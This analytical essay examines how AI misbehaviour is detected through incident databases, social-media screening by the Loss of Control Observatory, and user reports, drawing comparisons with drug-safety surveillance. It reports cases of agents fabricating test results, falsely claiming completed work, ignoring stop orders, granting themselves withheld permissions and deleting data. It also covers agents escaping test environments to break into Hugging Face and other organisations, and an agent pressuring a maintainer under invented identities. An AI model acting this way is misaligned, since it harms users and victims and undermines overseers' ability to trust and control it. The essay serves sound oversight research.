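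The paper also says its comparison covers 85 months from January 2019 to February 2025, but that period has only 74. The percentages fit 85 months: 13 matches are 15.3% of 85, and no whole number of matches is 15.3% of 74. Eighty-five months ending in February 2025 would start in February 2018, and 85 months starting in January 2019 would end in January 2026, after the paper's AIID data end. Either the stated dates are wrong or the calculation used the wrong months. The general finding of weak agreement may well hold after a correction, but the exact figures aren't reliable until the researchers publish one.

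### The case for expert panels

Abraham and colleagues conclude that a program cannot work out the phase from AIID's counts alone, and that a panel of experts should decide with help from the data. Health agencies did something similar during the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments had to act on incomplete case numbers. The researchers also argue that people will declare a phase anyway. In early 2026 an AIID blog post said that fraud using deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images made with AI) had become "a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* reported this as a study's finding.

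To show what experts could do, the researchers read AIID's reports on autonomous vehicles without using the DMV data. They assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so changes in total risk would mostly follow changes in mileage. They picked out three turning points: the first Waymo incident in California in February 2016, Cruise's arrival in June 2022, and its withdrawal in October 2023. A count of AIID entries would not have shown why these dates mattered.

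This is a reasonable argument but a weak test. The "panel" consisted of the researchers themselves, who already knew the history of the industry. When they analysed the DMV collisions statistically, they found a change in August 2023, close to Cruise's withdrawal, but none within five months of June 2022. They acknowledge that the method found changes in how many vehicles were on the road rather than in how safe each one was. A better test would give AIID's reports to several experts who had not seen the official records, ask each for a judgement separately, and then compare their answers with the records. Trying this in a field whose history the experts know less well would also be worthwhile.

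### Deepfakes

Abraham and colleagues then turned to deepfakes, for which no official count exists. They used 296 AIID incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. As a stand-in for exposure, they took the number of stars, which work rather like bookmarks, that users had given eight deepfake tools on the software site GitHub, and halved the weight of old stars every 24 months. As a stand-in for attention, they used Google searches for "deepfake". Their model was:

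log(expected incidents) = a + b₁t + b₂t² + b₃ × searches + log(exposure)

Here t is time, and a and b stand for numbers that the model estimates from the data. The equation is close to the three-factor identity written in logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Stars stand in for exposure, and searches stand in for the probability of a report. The researchers treated the gap between actual and expected incidents as a measure of excess risk. This gap shifted upwards in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged, and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. They describe deepfakes as having gone from dormant to endemic.

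The researchers link the March 2022 shift to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion. But both tools appear to date from 2023, and the paper's appendix calls Roop the tool that set off the "2023 viral explosion", so they cannot have caused the shift. The date is also uncertain. When the researchers repeated the analysis with different rates of decay for the stars, the main break fell in February 2022 for two of them. For the original 24 months, it fell in September 2021.

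The stand-ins are also weak. Somebody can star a tool on GitHub without using it to commit fraud, and a fraudster may use a tool that isn't on GitHub. The link between searches and incidents was not statistically significant. The model also includes time as a variable, so the expected number of incidents would include part of any steady rise in real risk.

The choice of method can reverse the practical conclusion. The researchers' main analysis describes deepfakes since March 2022 as endemic and unmitigated, while their six-phase rules classify the same months as endemic and mitigated. A more detailed version classifies February to September 2025 as "rare and mitigated" because the number of stars had grown so much. AIID recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month in that period, the highest rate in the series.

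The paper's evidence on remedies is even weaker. It reports that risk fell significantly after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020, while international agreements had no such effect. The TikTok test compared the three months before the change with the three months after. AIID was recording about 0.3 deepfake incidents a month around then, so one incident more or less could have decided the result.

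## Collecting reports from social media

Many people who would never fill in an incident form will post a screenshot of strange chatbot behaviour. The Loss of Control Observatory collects these posts instead of waiting for submissions. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs it with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the method and what it found on X between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026.

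The researchers study scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from what a system's users or developers intend. Most evidence of scheming had come from experiments, where a model may detect that it is being tested or play the part the prompt suggests. Databases of news articles helped little, because journalists prefer human stories to technical oddities and an entry can take months to appear. The Observatory counts scheming-related behaviour, a wider category that also includes acts that are misaligned or covert but not both. For example, it counts an agent that openly ignores an order to stop.

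### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The team searched for posts that mentioned AI, used a word suggesting misconduct or alarm, and included either an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. The word lists were very broad, ranging from "deceive" and "sandbag" to "yikes" and a skull emoji, and the search returned 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model then discarded clearly irrelevant posts, with instructions to keep any doubtful ones. That left 183,420 posts, or about 5%. The paper's abstract calls these "transcripts", but a post could pass the filter with any image that the model classified as possibly relevant.

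A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each remaining post with its images and scored it from 0 to 9. Only 895 posts (about one in 205) scored 5 or higher, which the team treats as credible.

The team merged posts about the same event in three stages. A program first grouped posts with similar wording, which gave 809 groups. It then joined groups about the same product and the same kind of action, such as Claude deleting data, if the posts fell within 60 days of each other and their wording was at least slightly similar. That left 690 groups. Finally, the team reviewed every group of three or more posts and corrected some, which brought the total to 698 incidents. They call this last stage manual but list Claude Opus 4.6 as the software used for it, so a model seems to have done at least part of the review.

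One event accounts for more than half of the merging. An agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop, and 112 posts described this. The other 783 posts describe 697 incidents, so at least 611 of those incidents were each described in only one post.

In the final review, the team corrected a serious mistake by the program, which had combined six users' separate accounts of Claude deleting data. The team also made a smaller mistake by counting five posts about the programming platform Replit as five incidents. According to their descriptions, two posts concern the same deleted database, two concern the same wiped codebase, and the fifth is a round-up of failures by several agents. The database also appears to be the one that a Replit agent reportedly deleted in July 2025, three months before the study period began. A couple of extra incidents hardly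 matter in a total of 698, but the team did not review groups of only two posts, and incidents are evidently dated by when somebody posted about them.

### What the scores mean

The scoring instructions tell the model to choose the lower score when in doubt and to assume an ordinary error unless the evidence suggests otherwise. In shortened form, the scale and the results were:

| Score | What the post shows | Incidents |
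|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Nothing relevant, or a plain error, a joke or deliberate misuse | not counted |
| 2 | A claim without evidence | not counted |
| 3–4 | Some evidence, but an innocent explanation is still plausible | not counted |
| 5 | Clear evidence that makes an innocent explanation less likely, but it is partial, the behaviour is minor, or there are doubts about credibility | 516 |
| 6 | Strong evidence of behaviour that is limited in scope or severity | 152 |
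| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence that would concern a sceptical expert | 29 |
| 8 | As for 7, but more severe, more strategic, or both misaligned and covert | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert behaviour | 0 |

Nearly three-quarters of the incidents scored 5, a score that still allows for doubts about credibility. The score combines the quality of the evidence with the severity of the behaviour. A perfectly documented small lie would get a 6 at most, while a grave act known only from a partial screenshot might get a 5. An investigator deciding which reports to believe would want separate scores for evidence and severity. The model also scores harm separately, as well as how unfamiliar the behaviour is, which could help with behaviour that has no category yet.

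To choose a model for this work, the team compared nine language models' scores for 52 posts with the consensus scores of two experts. They measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, in which a difference of two points counts four times as much as a difference of one. Kappa was 0.70 between the two experts and 0.77 between their consensus and Claude Opus 4.6, the highest of the nine models.

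This doesn't mean that the model judges posts better than a person. The consensus was usually the average of the two experts' scores, and averaging cancels some of each expert's random error, so almost anyone will agree with the average more closely than with one expert. If kappa behaves roughly like a correlation, 30% of the variation in each expert's scores is error. Averaging halves that to 15%, and a third expert as good as the other two would agree with the average at about

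0.70 / √(0.70 + 0.15) = 0.76

The model did about as well as another expert would have. That is a useful result, since no expert could score 183,420 posts.

But the test can't show how many of the 895 credible reports are mistakes. The team chose the 52 posts to include examples of every behaviour they were looking for, along with some irrelevant posts. In the real stream, nearly all posts are irrelevant. If the model wrongly gave a score of 5 or more to one in 500 irrelevant posts, about 365 of the 895 reports would be mistakes, yet a test on 52 posts would probably not contain any such errors.

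A better check would be to have experts judge a random sample of 200 of the 895. If they confirmed 160, the true share among all 895 would probably be between 74% and 85%. The experts would also need to look at a sample of the posts that the cheaper model discarded, because the 52-post test covered only the scoring.

### What the posts describe

The incident that scored 8 involved an AI agent that offered a change to matplotlib, widely used free software for drawing charts. When the volunteer in charge rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing that person of prejudice. The agent's owner later shared its instructions, which did not explicitly call for this. The agent's behavior was strategic but hardly covert, and the researchers' table lists the incident under misalignment rather than scheming.

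Other incidents fit the strict definition better. Agents invented test results, claimed to have fixed faults that were still there, or said they had saved files when they hadn't. One pretended for seven hours to be a different company's model. The chatbot Grok told a user for months about review queues and ticket numbers that did not exist. Coding agents also published changes despite explicit instructions not to, and some gave themselves permissions that their users had withheld. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no case of a model deliberately underperforming on a test or faking good behaviour during training, but an ordinary user would have no way to see either.

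Most of the harm was minor or reversible, because the agents worked mainly with code and data that people could restore. One exception was an agent that erased an entire drive of photographs and client work, accumulated over years, after its user asked it to clear a cache. The researchers say that the agent misinterpreted the instruction, yet the incident scored at least 5 on a scale that is supposed to keep ordinary errors below that. They acknowledge that poor understanding could explain the worst harms in the data at least as well as scheming, and that it is hard to distinguish failing to follow instructions from pursuing different goals.

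Some evidence about motives is also weaker than it looks. In several incidents, the agent "admitted" its deception after the user confronted it, and one said it had faked a result so that the user would stop being angry. But a language model accused of deception may confess because the conversation seems to call for it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues give a similar warning about incidents that depend on a model's written reasoning. A false statement that a file exists is better evidence, because someone can check for the file.

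Investigators with more access can separate these questions more easily. METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR found 18 of them in its own tests and took most of the others from documents published by Anthropic and OpenAI. METR scores each case separately for how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and how much it concealed. Twenty-five cases involved some of both, but no agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs. METR warns that companies may have missed or withheld much worse incidents.

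AIID held only a small fraction of the Observatory's incidents, which is unsurprising given its scale. According to Atherton (2025), AIID assigned about 100 new incident numbers between August and October 2025, for incidents ranging from deepfake scams to data leaks, while the Observatory found 319 incidents in its last 32 days. The two also count different things. Many of the Observatory's incidents harmed nobody, and AIID's editors would probably have rejected them if anyone had submitted them.

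### More incidents or more misbehaviour

The Observatory found 65 incidents in the first 32 days of the study and 319 in the last 32, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, and posts that mentioned AI and included a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. The researchers estimate that incidents grew by about 47% a month, or roughly 27% after adjusting for the volume of both kinds of post. Even the adjusted growth is far more than chance would produce.

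False alarms are unlikely to explain the increase. If the model wrongly passed a fixed share of irrelevant posts, false alarms would have risen only about 1.7-fold, as the number of posts did. The adjustments also make it unlikely that people were merely complaining about AI more. But the volume of complaints is a poor measure of how much people use AI or how readily they report its misbehaviour.

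Use of agents in particular was growing rapidly. OpenClaw, the agent software involved in both the deleted emails and the hostile blog post, came out in November 2025, so hardly anyone could have reported on it in the study's first month. During the study, several major AI companies also released models better suited to working as agents. By early 2026, people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026).

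A shift from chatbots to agents could produce the whole increase, even after adjusting for the number of posts. Suppose one in 100 screened posts about agents describes a credible incident, compared with one in 10,000 about chatbots, which mostly can't delete anything. If agents' share of the posts grew from 20% to 60%, the share of all posts with a credible incident would rise from 0.21% to 0.60%. The study found a rise from 0.21% to 0.61%. The proportions in this example are invented, so the match isn't evidence of what happened, but the study's figures are compatible with agents behaving no worse in March than in October.

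Changes in reporting could have the same effect. The score depends on the quality of the evidence, so if users learn to attach a readable transcript to their complaints, more complaints will reach 5. The matplotlib story, which broke in mid-February, during the last 32 days, may also have led readers to look at their own agents more suspiciously or realise that others would be interested in what they had seen.

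Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept most of this. They write that the increase could reflect more capable models, wider use of agents, a greater tendency to misbehave or changes in reporting. They also say their method cannot reliably track how a model's tendencies change over time. They note that X overrepresents technology professionals, so their data may include too many incidents involving coding agents and too few involving AI in schools or hospitals. Employees often can't share transcripts from work, and many users would not recognise scheming if they saw it. The researchers therefore think the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than their count, though they can't tell by how much.

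Later counts make a steady rise in danger look less likely. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double the number in June, based on findings the Observatory shared with the *Guardian*. But the study had already found 319 in the 32 days to 12 March, or about ten a day. Unless July's figure was well above 300, the daily rate had only returned to that level after falling by about half. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) gives a total of more than 1,600 for 2026 so far, an average of about 230 a month if the count runs to the end of July.

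Changes in what people chose to post probably explain a good part of the halving in reports between March and June and the doubling in July. Developers may also have fixed some common faults, and new releases may have introduced others, but the danger from AI agents is unlikely to have changed that much. AI incidents received plenty of publicity that summer. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, discusses several that surfaced within a few weeks, in which models had broken out of their limits and acted on real systems. If the Observatory published daily counts, anyone could check whether July's rise began before or after those stories.

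A company could learn much more from its own logs. *We should start looking for scheming in the wild*, an article on the forum LessWrong, proposes searching records of real use for scheming and calculating the share of sessions that contain it. Tracking that share by model and month would prevent growing use or a viral story from being mistaken for worse behaviour. The Observatory has no access to such records, and its researchers acknowledge that they lack the denominator for this share.

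### Drug reactions on Twitter and Facebook

Drug safety researchers tried a similar idea a decade earlier. Between 2014 and 2017, WEB-RADR, a European project of regulators, drug companies and academics, tested whether social media posts could reveal new drug reactions. The appeal was much the same as for AI, since patients were already discussing their medicines in public but most reactions never reached a regulator.

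In *Assessment of the Utility of Social Media for Broad-Ranging Statistical Signal Detection*, Caster, Dietrich and colleagues (2018) studied 75 drugs. They collected public posts from March 2012 to March 2015, 4.3 million for one set of drugs and 2.0 million for another, and used software to find mentions of a drug and a reaction. They then applied simple counts and the usual disproportionality measures to both the posts and the reports VigiBase received over the same period.

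They used two lists of known problems for comparison: 200 safety signals that experts had confirmed and 62 changes to American drug labels. They measured how well each source separated real reactions from false ones using the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen real reaction ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin.

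| | Twitter and Facebook | VigiBase |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, confirmed signals | 0.47–0.53 | 0.64–0.69 |
| AUC, label changes | 0.48–0.53 | 0.55–0.67 |
| Confirmed signals detected early, at best | 31 of 200 | 66 of 200 |
| Label changes detected early, at best | 4 of 62 | 17 of 62 |

VigiBase reports were only moderately useful for ranking pairs, but the social media posts were useless. Caster and colleagues concluded that they could not recommend broad statistical screening of Twitter and Facebook if it took resources from other safety work. The few early detections are weak evidence for screening, because a method that flags pairs almost at random will sometimes flag a real one early.

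WEB-RADR's *IMI1 Final Project Report* likewise describes social media as having "limited utility" as a stand-alone source, but names a few niches where posts might help, such as skin discomfort, drug tolerance and elevated mood. According to a presentation on the project published by EMA, the policy recommendations were that companies should not have to search social media or turn posts into case reports, but could choose to look for signals in posts. Regulators and industry had worried that treating millions of posts like ordinary reports would make the existing system less effective.

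The failure was partly technical. The software mostly matched strings of text, so it would struggle when patients misspelled a drug's name or described a symptom in slang. *The Value of Social Media Analysis for Adverse Events Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a review of 60 later studies, calls this approach extremely basic even for its time and argues that it severely weakens the project's conclusion. A current language model would read the posts better.

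Even better reading of posts would miss reactions that patients don't post about. *Can social media data lead to earlier detection of drug‐related adverse events?* (Duh, Cremieux and colleagues, 2016) compared a website where patients review medicines with FAERS, the American database of drug reactions. Among cases of pain in users of the cholesterol drug atorvastatin, 2.5% of those on the website were serious, compared with 38.2% of those in FAERS. Seriously ill people may be less likely to write reviews, and doctors and manufacturers, who send many of the reports to FAERS, concentrate on serious cases.

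### Symptoms and transcripts

WEB-RADR's poor result applies only partly to AI, because the posts contain different kinds of evidence. A reader cannot examine a headache that someone reports after taking a new drug, and even a perfect description would not show whether the drug, a cold or a bad night's sleep caused it. A post about an AI system can include a transcript, which contains some of the event itself. If an agent writes that it has saved a file and the next command shows an empty folder, a reader can see that the statement is false without relying on the user's interpretation.

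Shaffer Shane and colleagues claim that nobody can doctor a shared link to a conversation. But many of the most interesting incidents involve agents running on a user's own computer, where the usual evidence is an easily forged screenshot. The researchers instructed the model to give implausible posts lower scores, which would catch a clumsy joke more easily than a careful fake. They compare their data with Yellow Card reports, which are useful even though nobody can verify every one. Yellow Card staff can at least contact the person who filed a report, whereas the Observatory's team looked into the background of only some incidents.

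The two projects also used their data to answer different questions. WEB-RADR tested whether counts of posts could pick out real drug reactions from a long list of candidates. A few genuine accounts don't help with that if they are mixed in with thousands of irrelevant posts. The Observatory needs only a handful of well-documented cases to show that agents sometimes deceive their users in ordinary work, even if many of its other incidents turn out to be mistakes. WEB-RADR's result gives no reason to doubt that finding. It is a strong warning, however, against using post counts to judge whether one model is worse than another or whether agents in general are getting worse, since good evidence in each post doesn't make the sample representative.

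WEB-RADR also had a list of right answers, which the Observatory lacks. Researchers could build one for AI by combining reports of misbehaviour that developers later confirmed in their own logs with plausible claims that proved false. They could then test how well the Observatory's scores separate the two. The list would be short at first and would over-represent companies that publish their failures.

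In the meantime, the Observatory could treat a promising post as the start of a report. Its researchers suggest contacting the people who post, and a user who has shared a screenshot may well be willing to supply the full log, the model version and the original instructions. WEB-RADR's phone app, which let people report directly, brought in relatively few reports in Europe, but their clinical quality was close to that of reports from the usual channels, and some contributed to confirmed signals.

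## How early reports reveal new dangers

A handful of reports has sometimes been enough to show that a danger exists, though not how common it is. The best-known example is thalidomide, a sedative that the German company Grünenthal began selling in October 1957 and that many women took in early pregnancy. Over the next few years, West German doctors saw growing numbers of babies with missing or severely shortened limbs, a malformation so rare that most of them had never seen it before. In November 1961 the Hamburg paediatrician Widukind Lenz, who had been questioning the mothers, warned the company, and it withdrew the drug within two weeks. The Australian obstetrician William McBride had separately linked the drug to malformations. In a short letter published in *The Lancet* that December, he wrote that almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide had multiple severe malformations,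 while only about 1.5% of babies normally have any malformation.

Two observant doctors discovered that thalidomide caused birth defects, which no planned study had found, but it took four years, and the drug harmed about 10,000 babies. The malformations were obvious at birth, but their cause was a pill the mother had taken about eight months earlier. Many of the mothers Lenz questioned did not mention the pill at first because they thought it was harmless.

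### Six clots in 6.8 million doses

A reporting system can reveal dangers much faster when somebody is watching it. On 13 April 2021, 42 days after Americans began receiving Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine, two federal health agencies recommended pausing its use. After about 6.8 million doses, they had six reports of a blood clot in the veins that drain the brain, combined with a low platelet count. All six patients were women between 18 and 48 who had fallen ill within two weeks of the injection, and one had died.

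The clots alone would hardly have stood out. Between about 5 and 15 people per million have one each year, so one to four cases would be expected among 6.8 million people in any two weeks. But platelets help blood to clot, and doctors almost never see such a clot in a patient with a low platelet count. European regulators had also just described the same combination after AstraZeneca's vaccine, so American officials knew what to look for. By 23 April the total had reached 15 cases, partly because the announcement had alerted doctors to the combination.

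Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, found that the evidence for 72% of the withdrawals consisted of reports of individual cases. The median time from the first reported reaction to the first withdrawal was six years. A quarter of the drugs came off the market within about a year, but another quarter took 15 years or more, and the delay did not consistently shorten over the decades. The review covers only withdrawn drugs, so it can't show how many similar reports were false alarms.

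Volunteers have also found things nobody had asked them to look for. Galaxy Zoo asked them only to classify galaxies by shape, but in August 2007 the Dutch schoolteacher Hanny van Arkel noticed a blue smudge beside one galaxy and asked about it on the project's forum. Astronomers found that it was an enormous cloud of glowing gas, now called Hanny's Voorwerp ("object" in Dutch). They think the brilliant centre of the neighbouring galaxy lit up the gas and has since faded. Other volunteers used the forum to collect pictures of small, round, green objects. Astronomers then searched the survey for more of these "Green Peas", found about 250, and in 2009 described them as compact galaxies that form stars unusually fast.

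Volunteers could not have reported the blue smudge or the green colour through the buttons, which only recorded votes on a galaxy's shape. An AI reporting form likewise needs a free-text box for anything odd, and someone to read the entries.

### Why a common harm can stay hidden

Six reports were alarming because the combination was almost unheard of, whereas six extra reports of headaches would have been unremarkable. Similarly, suppose a company receives, on average, one report every ten months that an AI agent has switched off its own monitoring. If reports arrive at random, the chance of three or more in a single month is about 1 in 6,500, so three in a month would justify an urgent investigation.

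Now suppose the same company receives 1,000 reports of wrong answers a month. Random variation alone has a standard deviation of about 32, the square root of 1,000, so three extra reports would go unnoticed. If the model became 5% more likely to give wrong answers, the 50 extra reports would put the total only about 1.6 standard deviations above normal, and a busy month or a newspaper story could easily produce as many.

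The painkiller Vioxx shows how much harm can go unnoticed when a drug causes a common illness. Merck sold it from 1999 to September 2004, mostly to people with arthritis, many of whom were already at risk of a heart attack because of their age. When one of them had a heart attack, the doctor had little reason to blame the painkiller. Merck withdrew Vioxx after a trial in which patients taking it had about twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events as patients taking a placebo. The FDA researcher David Graham and colleagues later estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. That is many times the number of babies thalidomide harmed, yet no doctor could have recognised the pattern from a few patients.

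### How long three reports take

For a rare and striking event, the average wait for a given number of reports is:

days = reports needed / (sessions per day × events per session × share reported)

Suppose that people hold 50 million sessions a day with an AI model, that it does something dangerous in one session per million, and that one event in 1,000 leads to a report. There are then 50 events and 0.05 reports a day, so three reports take:

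3 / (50,000,000 × 0.000001 × 0.001) = 60 days

If people report one event in 100, three reports take 6 days. These are averages, and with so few reports the actual times vary widely. At the lower reporting rate, there is a 5% chance that the third report arrives within about 16 days and a 5% chance that it takes more than 126 days.

Real reporting rates vary far more than tenfold. If AI users reported 6% of events, the median share for drug reactions, the third report would arrive after one day on average. If they reported one in 17,000, the rate for the mild effects of the glaucoma drops, that report would take an average of 1,020 days.

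The number of people affected before the third report depends only on the share who report. If one in 1,000 does, about 3,000 events will happen by then. A product with a tenth of the sessions would take 600 days to reach the third report, after the same number of events. A growing user base therefore only shortens the wait, while getting more people to report also reduces the harm.

In practice the wait could be longer. If users split their reports equally among three databases that did not share them, each database would need 180 days on average to receive three. A company may also replace the model before three reports arrive. At the lower reporting rate, the chance of three or more reports in 30 days is about 19%.

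### Who noticed AI failures first

The AI failures for which companies have published dates suggest that users are good at noticing changes in products they use every day. However, users had no part in finding the most alarming failures.

| Failure | Who noticed first | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025 | A few testers before release, then users | 3 days from the start of the release |
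| Faults in Claude, August 2025 | Users | About a month from the first fault to its repair |
| Faults in Claude Code, March 2026 | Users | About six weeks of complaints |
| OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face, with AI monitoring | Days for Hugging Face; OpenAI recognised its own agents a week after the attack's peak |
| Claude inside three organisations, from April 2026 | Anthropic, searching old records | About three months |

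On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Users widely complained that the model had begun to praise almost any idea, and VentureBeat (2025) reports that it supported delusions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the problem was clear to the company by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version the next day.

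OpenAI had missed several chances to catch the problem earlier. Before the release, a few expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but none of the company's evaluations specifically measured flattery, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, which it thinks probably made the flattery worse because people tend to favour agreeable answers. Someone counting only users' ratings would have judged the update a success, even though users' complaints showed what was wrong.

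The faults in Claude took longer to find because they did not affect everyone in the same way. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) reports that the first fault lasted from 5 August to 4 September and worsened on 29 August. At its peak on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Two other faults overlapped with it. One put corrupted text into answers, and the other, in the software that prepares models to run on Google's chips, interfered with how a model chose its words. The complaints looked like ordinary variation at first, because each fault had different symptoms on different machines and no single cause explained all the reports.

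Anthropic's tests missed the problems users described, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Willison, in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's explanation that its privacy rules also made the search harder, since engineers could not freely read conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Users who included the conversation with their complaint therefore helped more than those who only wrote that Claude had become stupid. Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it identify and isolate the faults.

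Much the same happened in 2026, when users complained for six weeks about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes three unrelated changes, each affecting different users at different times. In one, Anthropic made the agent reason less by default because its tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks. Users soon reported that the agent seemed less intelligent, as The Decoder recounts, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. Another change, on 26 March, was meant to clear old reasoning once after an hour of inactivity, but a coding error cleared it at every later step, so the agent kept losing the record of why it had done things.

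In all these cases the complaints turned out to be right. But companies rarely publish investigations of unfounded complaints, so these examples don't show how often users are right when they say a model has got worse.

In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) examined incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 in Microsoft's services for running generative AI models. People, rather than automatic monitors, detected 38.3% of these incidents, compared with 13.7% for Microsoft's other cloud services. The AI services also had a higher rate of false alarms (11.0% against 3.8%), and their incidents took about 1.7 times as long to bring under control.

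Microsoft had adapted many of the monitors for its AI services from other kinds of software. A typical monitor might raise an alarm if more than 4% of requests to a service failed within an hour. Such a monitor would miss a model that answers promptly but wrongly, because no requests fail. Chen and colleagues found that users often reported this kind of fault. Almost half of the AI services were also still in development or preview, so their monitoring may have been immature.

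The 38.3% figure does not measure what volunteers can do, because it includes reports from Microsoft's own engineers as well as customers. Most of the serious incidents were slow services or failed deployments rather than bad answers, and the records omit incidents that neither a person nor a monitor noticed.

### Agents outside their test environments

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped agents peaked between 11 and 13 July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company discovered the intrusion itself, using language models to find suspicious patterns in its security records. When it announced the attack on 16 July, it knew that AI agents were responsible but not which model they ran on.

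At first, OpenAI did not know who had attacked Hugging Face either. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes how OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an internal tool flagged unusual activity involving login credentials, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that the attackers were its own agents. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) adds that on 19 July the agents had also broken into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

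Hugging Face was an unusually capable victim, and the think tank IST notes that the company's use of AI for defence may have made detection easier. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the two organisations it could reach had not noticed the break-ins.

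In one of these cases, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. PyPI's automatic security systems removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. But nobody connected the package with Claude until Anthropic read its own records.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in one of its own routine tests, according to its *Incident Report*. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) quotes AISI's count of 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer, who spotted the code and refused it.

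Meta also confirmed a case in August, according to Fortune (2026). Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May (Willison, 2026), but Google did not confirm this until September. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research institute GovAI, says that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, the victims and government testers. An ordinary user with a reporting form would have had nothing to report, since the incidents all happened in tests or on other organisations' servers.

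### What early detection requires

These cases suggest that volunteers can give early warning of a dangerous behaviour when:

- someone outside the company can see the behaviour or its effects;
- that person recognises it as abnormal;
- it happens, and people report it, often enough for a few reports to arrive soon;
- somebody can trace the reports to a particular model;
- the reports arrive before any harm that nobody can undo.

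GPT-4o's flattery met these conditions about as well as any failure could. Anyone who used ChatGPT that weekend could see it, the change was sudden, and OpenAI knew which update to reverse. With thalidomide, by contrast, most of the harm had happened before anyone recognised the cause.

Tracing a report to a model is especially hard when the developer has published its weights, the numbers that make it work, so that people can run copies on their own computers. Matias and Zhang point out that the developer then can't easily observe what goes wrong. They cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that such models could power a worm, a program that spreads from device to device, and change the worm's strategy as it spreads. People might report infected computers within hours but have no way to tell which model was responsible.

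Models that a laboratory uses only internally usually do not meet the first condition. The laboratory may also run them in ways that customers cannot. OpenAI gave the agents in the July attack far more room to reason than its products allow, and some of their tasks may have been impossible. Forlini reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their improvised message board came from the hardest 22%. Millions of ordinary sessions might never produce these circumstances.

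Slow psychological harm is hard to detect for another reason. Suppose 10 million people use a companion chatbot and 5% of them, or 500,000, would become depressed in a given year anyway. If the chatbot raises that number by 2%, it causes 10,000 extra cases, but each looks like an ordinary depression with several possible causes. Sidhu and colleagues argue that providers may be unable to detect harm with diffuse effects, so finding it depends entirely on reports from the people affected. But in this example, those people couldn't tell that the chatbot had caused their depression. As with Vioxx, someone would have to compare users with similar people who did not use the chatbot.

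People quickly noticed that GPT-4o had suddenly become more flattering, but not how the flattery affected anyone's health. If OpenAI had made the model slightly more flattering every month for two years, there would have been no sudden change to notice. The users most affected might also have been the ones who liked the model most.

A single catastrophe may happen without any earlier cases to report. If a model did something disastrous once in 10 billion sessions, at 50 million sessions a day it would happen about every 200 days. The first report would describe the disaster itself, so any early warning would have to come from reports of near misses.

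The crash that led to NASA's reporting system shows how valuable early reports can be. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after the crew misunderstood what their clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. They reported it to their airline, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA because no system existed to pass it on. AI near misses may be just as informative if a milder version of the disaster happens first and somebody can see it.

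### Whether clumsy attempts come first

Concealed behaviour is the hardest to detect from user reports, because users can report a deception only after noticing it. Better concealment can make reports fall while behaviour gets worse. Suppose one model deceives users in 1,000 sessions and they notice 10% of the deceptions, while its successor deceives them in 5,000 sessions and they notice 1%. Users would discover 100 deceptions by the first model and only 50 by its successor.

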